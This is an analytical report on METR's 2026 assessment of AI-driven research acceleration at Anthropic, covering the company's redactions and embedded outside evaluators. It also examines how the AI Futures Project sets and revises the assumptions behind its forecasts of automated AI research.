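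METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It did not need the survey to reach that conclusion, because it had its own test results and the model had been publicly available for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. However, Anthropic could not have used the evidence from those months when it decided in February whether the release was safe, because the model was not yet public.

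On 27 April METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review, one of the risk report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. In the second version, METR dropped two objections, including the one about the miscount, because it expected Anthropic to state that one person had never directly answered. It kept its objections to the survey's design and to the threat considered. Anthropic could correct the miscount by rewriting a sentence, but it would have needed a new survey or a new argument to answer the remaining objections.

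### Eleven weeks of company data

METR returned on 12 August to find out whether progress at Anthropic had sped up and how much of any change was due to AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff until 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and counts of code, as Zvi reports. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, though the agreed scope excluded the most sensitive topics. Anthropic assigned two specialists in measuring acceleration to help, and refused a few requests.

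METR worked from records and interviews. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR's findings therefore depend on Anthropic having recorded the models' test results correctly.

The main public result is METR's estimate that Anthropic's version of the capabilities index rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other reasonable analyses widen the range. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer version of the result, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023.

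| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to earlier |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis with other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

Much of the spread comes from an assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the assumption remained contestable even with full access to the scores. This matters a great deal to a forecaster, because a step that would have taken two years at the old pace takes about 22 months at 1.1 times that pace and about eight months at 2.9 times.

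The figure of 1.4 also has no agreed explanation. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR's overall judgement of about 2 draws on internal evidence as well as the index. Most, but not all, of the project's staff accepted it. They had started out sceptical. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the opening of METR's report, gives their reasoning that a clear acceleration would be surprising, because discoveries get harder and much of AI progress depends on adding computing power. They also listed ways they might still be wrong. The index favours tasks with checkable answers, which could make progress look faster than it is, but it has sometimes understated the growth in AI's effects on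 the world.

### What the unreleased models changed

Outsiders who looked only at public models could reasonably argue that the pace had not changed. They thought Anthropic's scores had jumped when Mythos appeared and otherwise risen as before. Zvi doubted this account but considered it valid until METR added the internal models.

Later models were needed to distinguish a one-time jump from a faster trend. Suppose an index normally rises by one point a month. After a single jump of six points, every later model is six points above the old trend line. If the monthly rise instead doubles to two points, a model released six months later is also six points above the old line, so the two cases look identical at that point. A model released after a year is 12 points above it.

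Anthropic had three newer models that the public had not seen. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and their training ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express. METR dated models by the day most employees could use them, so it could place unreleased and released models on the same timeline. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in its system card for Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure of 1.9 to the new models. The increase is small, but more importantly, a lasting rise in the growth rate became more plausible than a one-off jump.

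This result depended on observations available only inside the company, so an outsider could not have reached it by analysing the public data more carefully. Critics of the AI 2027 model and of Cotra's forecast, by contrast, needed only the published code and the skill to spot weak inputs.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, this guess implies that without AI, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace.

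The guess is subjective, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share, but there is a believable mechanism. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

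Staff polls suggested a much larger effect. In October, employees reported a 12-fold gain in productivity through emoji votes on Slack, the company's chat system. This was double the gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity is not the company's rate of progress. The polls also did not control who replied, so the doubling may partly reflect a change in who voted. This makes it less safe to assume that employees exaggerated equally in both polls and that the exaggeration cancels out when the results are compared.

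The 12-fold figure may still be compatible with a doubled pace. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 forecast based on biological anchors, now works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result in three steps:

1. If AI speeds up only the methods and not the growth of training runs, the methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 times, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
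2. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed-up in work has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. To keep up the new pace without faster growth in computing power, the help from AI has to keep increasing, so after several months it might need to be about 10 times.

The first two steps agree with Redwood Research's figure of 5.3 for a doubled pace. The third is sound economics and could explain why the staff's figure is so much higher, but the size of its effect is a guess. Cotra calls the figure of 10 very uncertain.

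The comparison also assumes that the employees, like Cotra, meant a speed-up of all their work, but those who responded with an emoji may have been thinking only of their coding. Crediting AI with only 80% of a doubling also lowers the required uplift to about 4.2 under Redwood Research's formula, far below what the staff reported. The polls are consistent with METR's estimate on one set of assumptions, but they do not confirm it.

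### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic had published with what the company had written privately. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa reports. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated the speed-up implied by one leading indicator in the private version and got 1.97.

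The published phrase was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader was unlikely to guess how close the estimate was to 2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The fault was in the presentation, and only someone who had read both versions could have detected it.

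The wording mattered because a doubling is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. By Cotra's account of the version in force since July, the threshold applies only when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power. Anthropic therefore had a motive to describe 1.97 as less than 2, though the wording does not prove that it acted on that motive.

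METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the longer assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but judged that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra read METR's findings and concluded that Anthropic had passed that threshold.

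The remaining disagreement is partly about the baseline. METR compared the present with March 2024 to October 2025, and warned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the fastest sustained rate before AI helped was 20% higher than METR's baseline, a measured ratio of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. But the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, and the "plausibly due to AI" condition is easy to meet if AI's share is anywhere near 80%. People with the same data could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

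### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic used its right of redaction to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are also missing.

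METR saw no evidence of a limit on algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible limits changed several times during the project and it was not confident in this finding. Outsiders cannot see what caused those changes, which is a serious loss for forecasters.

Earlier reviews had involved much less secrecy. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's review of the February risk report. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions except where it said so. The autumn project was more sensitive because it examined the causes of a company's speed-up, which are what its competitors most want to know.

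Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR worries about. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right call, but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

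The roadmap argument is strong for descriptions of methods but weaker for totals, since a rival can learn from the rate at which a company's algorithms improve that faster progress is possible, but not how to achieve it. A total can still help competitors decide that an approach is worth the money. METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them.

METR admitted that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". This is a bigger problem because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine them. Another competent team might have reached a different verdict, so readers lose more by seeing only METR's than they would if all the evidence had pointed the same way. The AI Futures Project had to accept that risk when it moved its forecasts earlier, largely because of METR's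 report.

### Dependence on the company's consent

Brinsa complains that although METR controlled the conclusions, Anthropic controlled the evidence. He also objects that a new model can help build its successor for months before the public learns it exists, so oversight that starts with a product launch may come too late.

Bot Mutiny points out four details that METR itself disclosed. Anthropic let METR use its models for free, and METR used them mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about that division.

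The dropped check is the most troubling of these because a company that can withdraw a question can prevent any reviewer from answering it, while tokens and job offers might bias a reviewer.

The charge of dependence has reasonable replies. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments. A colleague without the conflict of interest reviewed the work of the person who had received the job offer. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it did so prominently. Some of its conclusions were uncomfortable for Anthropic, including that the risk report was understated and that the company may have crossed a safety threshold in July. However, none of this shows how METR would have handled a finding that Anthropic badly wanted to suppress.

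It is also unclear which way a self-interested company would have pushed the finding. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors tend to like rapid progress, but the same finding creates difficulties for the company with regulators and under its own safety policy. The August wording erred towards less acceleration, which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic simply wanted an outsider to advertise its speed.

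Zvi would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them in exchange for the investigation. He argued that Congress should see the full report, and endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let legislators examine the evidence without the company's consent and without revealing it to competitors, though they would need advisers who could interpret it.

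McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish within weeks its own analysis of its pace, including where it stands against its safety policy. Outsiders could then compare that analysis with METR's, though it would come from the company that made the redactions. Kaplan released Anthropic's pretraining-loss record in December, so the company will sometimes publish internal measurements when it sees a use for them.

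### Evaluators who stay

The autumn assessment was a single project. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies for longer periods, on terms that differ from METR's earlier ones.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had received access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom supervisors station inside banks. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

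| Arrangement | Access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's February report | Unpublished documents and answers to questions | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
| METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact anything non-public, and removed most of the key evidence |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Like an employee's | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |
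| Assessors embedded at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

METR had wanted to end vetoes since the spring, when Anthropic could have blocked its review altogether. Without a veto, a company can't suppress a conclusion it dislikes, but readers still may not see the evidence. Much depends on what "narrow" means in practice at Anthropic. OpenAI's right to redact confidential information could in principle cover everything that Anthropic removed in the autumn.

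Delaying publication also makes findings less current. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would grow by almost 80% during a three-month delay. A request for a delay is weaker than a right to one, but an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may find the request hard to refuse.

Evaluators who stay can repeat the same staff survey every few months, which a visiting team cannot. They can also notice when a published statement differs from a private estimate, as the August statement did, before outsiders rely on it. But METR is now embedded at both companies, and if its staff misread one kind of evidence at one company, they may misread it at the other. OpenAI's other three assessors could catch such a mistake only if their agreed scopes overlap with METR's.

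## Ways to set the assumptions of a public model

Forecasters who publish a model have to choose a value for every parameter now, although evaluators inside companies may eventually give them better measurements. The AI Futures Project has tried several ways of choosing those values since it replaced its two AI 2027 models. It also publishes each forecaster's settings separately, so readers can see whose judgement led to which date.

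### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model on 31 December 2025. The model simulates progress at the leading AI company in three stages. The first stage, in which AI takes over coding, ends with an Automated Coder. In the second, AI acquires research taste until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher, at which point a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human team and no AI. In the third, those AI researchers build better successors, and the model estimates how quickly this leads to AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task, and then to superintelligence.

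The same loop runs through all three stages. The company's computing power and its coding labour, from people and AI together, determine how many experiments it can run. Research taste determines how much it learns from each one. The lessons make its software more efficient, which raises effective compute, the quantity Cotra used in 2020. More effective compute makes AI better at coding and at choosing experiments. The loop is slowed because new ideas get harder to find and because extra coding helps less when chips for experiments are scarce.

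The past growth of computing power and METR's time horizons come from data, but forecasters set most of the other assumptions by judgement, including what an Automated Coder requires and how fast research taste improves. One such parameter is how much more progress the best human researcher's taste produces than the median researcher's. In August 2026 Lifland raised his median estimate for it from 3.7 to 4, while Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, chose 4.35. Halstead also called the model's input data series "somewhat rough" and noted that nobody had updated them since December.

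Readers can enter their own values on the project's website and see the new forecast. Two people who disagree about a value can check whether the difference matters to the forecast date before they argue about it.

### Separate settings for Kokotajlo and Lifland

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in December, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Kokotajlo is a former insider and Lifland is a forecaster, so the gap fits the idea that insiders expect faster progress, but two people are far too few to test it.

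The most visible parameter, the current doubling time of METR's horizons, cannot explain the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts. Both had set it at 5.5 months. In April, Kokotajlo changed it to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, and their medians were still two years apart, at mid-2028 and mid-2030 respectively.

A rough calculation suggests a better explanation. In spring 2026, the best AI had a horizon of about 1.5 hours at 80% success. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, Kokotajlo's median estimate from April, the horizon must double another 10.4 times.

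| Assumption | Months to an Automated Coder | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling every 4.5 months | 47 | Early 2030 |
| Steady doubling every 4 months | 42 | Autumn 2029 |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less | 27 | Mid-2028 |

Changing the doubling time by half a month moves the forecast by only five months. Letting the doublings get shorter moves it by 15 months, almost exactly to Kokotajlo's date. Neither forecaster used these settings, and Lifland also expects some acceleration, but he then adds time for undiscovered flaws in the model, which cancels part of its effect. How sharply progress speeds up, the contestable assumption that dominated the 2025 dispute, is therefore still the most likely source of most of the gap between their forecasts.

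The forecasters publish such adjustments separately from the model's output. Lifland did the same in 2025, and he now thinks his adjusted date of 2030 looks more accurate than the model's. A reader who distrusts Lifland's instincts can ignore his adjustment and use the model's output.

Published settings also help other people examine their own views. In the forum discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one commenter first said their own estimate for the arrival of a superhuman coder was closer to Kokotajlo's. After going through the numbers, they decided it was closer to Lifland's, and admitted that their views were not very stable.

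### The revisions of April and August

The April revision made both medians one and a half to two years earlier. The forecasters had switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three working years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With steady doubling, his shorter doubling time, which rests mostly on data, would save 18 months, and his lower target would save another six.

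The AI Futures Project also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated research would come sooner than the forecasters expected. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be good evidence against one by then, so the fact that some do must count slightly in favour. The effect was small because many other researchers at the companies expect later dates.

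In August the dates hardly moved but the method changed. Lifland and colleagues now ran the model with three different ways of locating an Automated Coder: METR's time horizons, the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift. For uplift, the simple version of the calculation is

months to an Automated Coder = D × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

where D is how long (uplift − 1) takes to double. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20. These give 21 months, or spring 2028. The next table changes one of his inputs at a time.

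| Input changed | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift now is 1.04, roughly his lower limit | 44 |
| Uplift now is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | 13 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift needed is 32, as in the full model | 25 |

Present uplift has the widest effect. Kokotajlo set it at 2 after weighing METR's trials, Anthropic's staff survey and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for research labour as a whole. For the doubling time of (uplift − 1), he began with Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, those figures imply a doubling time of two months. He lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and then to five, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

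If staff exaggerate by a constant factor, the doubling time is unaffected only if that factor applies to the gain, (uplift − 1), rather than the whole multiplier. Dividing both survey answers by 1.2 changes them from 1.25 and 4 to about 1.04 and 3.3, which shortens the doubling time from two months to just over one month.

Outsiders can check the other two methods more easily. METR publishes its horizons, and AI companies report or leak their revenue, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. But revenue also depends on how many chips a company reserves for customers and how much it charges. The forecasters gave uplift the most weight because they have a clearer idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder implies. This choice is defensible, but it makes the forecast depend mainly on uplift, which is the hardest of the three for the public to check.

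All three methods gave Kokotajlo much the same date, which struck him and made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the parameters for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, though Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift calculation before he finalized his parameters for it.

### From 2030 to 2027

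METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared on 5 November. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues published a forecast with dates years earlier than those in their previous one. They interpreted METR's figures as meaning that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Attributing 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9 to AI gives about the same figure. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

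A result this unlikely under the model suggests that some of the model's inputs or its structure were wrong. The forecasters suspected several causes but weren't sure which were responsible, so they compared a range of simpler methods with a filtered version of their own model that kept only the simulated runs matching METR's result.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
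| The labour uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's record of how far it has automated research tasks continues | Late 2027 |
| Each index point keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

In a post that thezvi quotes, Lifland said he moved his forecast from about 2030 to 2027 because of METR's finding of a nearly twofold acceleration "due to AI". However, METR had attributed only part of the acceleration to AI.

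METR's report affected the forecast by showing that progress had become faster and suggesting that AI was the main cause, so that better AI should make progress faster still. The first row of the table depends only on the faster pace. Someone who rejects METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration still has to explain why the recent pace would not lead to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. The filtered model also depends on METR's guess. If AI caused 40% of the acceleration instead of 80%, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.4, and the filter would keep runs much closer to the August forecast.

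Readers cannot check that guess because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish gives a partial second opinion in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. He is not a disinterested source.

The table's rows are also less independent than they look, because most of them use figures from Anthropic. An unusual year at that company would move those rows together. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic has not released such detailed records of its agents' everyday work as OpenAI has. So forecasters cannot tell whether Anthropic's agents fail at ordinary tasks as often as OpenAI's do.

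Filtering can also keep runs that match the present for the wrong reason. The surviving runs come from the extreme end of the original forecast and match METR's figure by combining unusual parameter values. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. If the real speed-up has a cause that the model leaves out, these runs may predict the future badly. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates became later, because this implied that the help from AI was growing more slowly than in most of the surviving runs.

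Mowshowitz asked whether people should be this sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's chart. The forecasters warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors. But ignoring METR's report would have meant keeping settings under which METR's findings were almost impossible. A forecaster can instead estimate the probability that METR's account is right and use it to weight the forecasts for each case. Suppose the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is 65% if the account is right and 20% if it is badly wrong. Someone who is 70% sure of the account should forecast 52%, and someone who is 50% sure should forecast 43%.

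### What a measured speed implies

Suppose a milestone needs 24 months of progress at the historical rate. If progress is a constant 1.3, 2 or 3 times as fast, the milestone takes about 18, 12 or 8 months. These multiples span METR's range for Anthropic.

The forecast changes if the speed itself keeps rising. If it starts at s times the historical rate and doubles every D months, the wait is

months = D × log₂(1 + 24 ln 2 ÷ (s × D))

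| Speed now | Stays constant | Doubles every 12 months | Doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 18 | 13 | 10 |
| 2 times | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 times | 8 | 7 | 6 |

If the speed stays constant, the uncertainty in METR's estimate makes a difference of ten months. If the speed doubles every six months, the difference is only four months. In that case, the present speed matters less than how quickly it is rising, and METR's single assessment gives much less information about the rise.

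Two measurements would not be enough to determine the trend either. The forecasters' second filter used a speed-up of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. Those two points fit a speed that doubles about every 12 months, but they also fit a speed whose part above 1 doubles every 3.3 months. Reaching the same milestone would take about ten months under the first trend, about eight under the second, and 14 if the speed stayed at 1.7. Progress could also slow down again. A company that moved at twice the historical rate for six months and then returned to the historical rate would need 18 months in all.

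The 24 months are also an assumption, since nobody has measured the distance to a Superhuman AI Researcher. If the speed is constant, an error in that distance changes the wait by the same proportion.

### Alternatives to one author's choice

The AI Futures Project's three forecasters each choose their own values for the model's assumptions. Other fields have developed methods that rely less on one person's judgement, and some of these methods suit AI forecasting, where the best-informed people cannot show their evidence.

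| Method | Secrecy | Bias | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One author chooses | The author can use private impressions | Nothing corrects it | A named person answers for every value |
| Panel weighted by test scores (Cooke's method) | Experts give numbers and keep their reasons private | Test questions expose general overconfidence | Each expert has a score |
| Adversarial collaboration | Works badly if one side cannot share its evidence | Each side looks for the other's | Both sides record what would change their minds |
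| Ranges instead of points | A company can give a range and withhold the figure | People tend to make ranges too narrow | Weak, unless someone scores width as well as accuracy |
| Indicators agreed in advance | Needs public data or an evaluator with access | Stops people from moving the standard later | Strong, because the forecast passes or fails on a set date |

Having one author choose the assumptions is quick and keeps the model consistent, but the assumptions are only as good as that author's judgement, as with the 10% shortening in the AI 2027 model. Publishing several people's settings is an easy improvement because readers can then take the median, which helped accuracy in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

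Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a stricter method that risk analysts have used for subjects such as nuclear accidents and volcanoes. Each expert gives a low, middle and high estimate, first for test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, and then for the real questions. The true answer should fall between the low and high estimates 90% of the time. If it falls outside on five of ten test questions, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated person would do that badly only about once in 600 attempts. Cooke multiplies this accuracy score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and the product sets the expert's weight. Anyone below a minimum accuracy gets no weight.

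Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 such studies in 2017. When they scored the panels on the same test questions that had set the weights, weighting beat a simple average in all but one study. Because that comparison is biased towards weighting, they also set the weights on 80% of the questions and scored the panels on the rest. Weighting still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, which were about twice as informative, while accuracy was somewhat lower than with the simple average.

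An AI panel could draw its test questions from benchmark results and company revenue due within a few months. Insiders could take part without revealing their reasons. Some might score well only because they had already seen an unreleased model's results, but that knowledge would be useful if the parameter concerned their own company. A harder problem is that people who do well on such questions may not be good at predicting when an Automated Coder will arrive. The 2022 tournament could not show whether they are. Cooke's method is therefore better suited to parameters that forecasters can soon check, such as next year's doubling time, than to the arrival date.

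Adversarial collaboration asks opponents to work out together why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute tried it with 22 people for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Half were experts worried about AI, who put the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The other half, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for the questions that could be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Neither group moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

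That is poor evidence that structured debate produces agreement, though the participants were arguing about a whole century, and a timeline model's parameters are much narrower questions. Kokotajlo and Lifland could use the same procedure to find which result in the next six months would bring their settings closest together. An insider and an outsider would find this harder, because the insider may be unable to reveal the fact that matters most.

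This model has used ranges for longer, since every parameter is already a distribution. Even so, the speed-up measured in November fell outside nearly all of Kokotajlo's runs. A forecast can be too narrow even when every input has a range, because the model's structure is still fixed. Halstead corrected for this by hand in August, lowering the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

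Ranges can also reduce the harm from secrecy. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI's speed-up was not yet twofold. A range, such as 1.5 to 2.3, would have been more useful and would have revealed no more about the company's methods.

The AI Futures Project has come closest to agreeing on indicators in advance. In January 2026 it invited the public to forecast that year's benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion, and since February it has graded the predictions of AI 2027. In April it judged that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70% to 90%. In November it found that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The first two results combine many indicators and the third uses one, so they are compatible, but a reader could cite whichever suited their argument.

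The list of indicators also changed. In August the forecasters dropped predictions for 2025 that were out of date and lowered their estimate of how much AI had helped research when the scenario began. Their largest miss was on public attention to AI, and they wondered whether they had chosen a bad measure of it. Each change has a good reason, but forecasters leave less room for their own preferences if they agree on the list and the scoring formula beforehand.

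An obvious indicator for the dispute about 2027 is whether Anthropic's speed keeps rising. In May 2027, AI's speed-up will be 1.7 if it stays at its current level and 2.4 if it doubles every 12 months. METR's interval for Anthropic's overall pace, 1.5 to 2.8, includes both values, so repeating the measurement in May might not show which is right. By November 2027 the doubling path would reach 3.4, far enough from 1.7 for METR's method to distinguish them, but most of the dates in the forecasters' own table will have passed by then.
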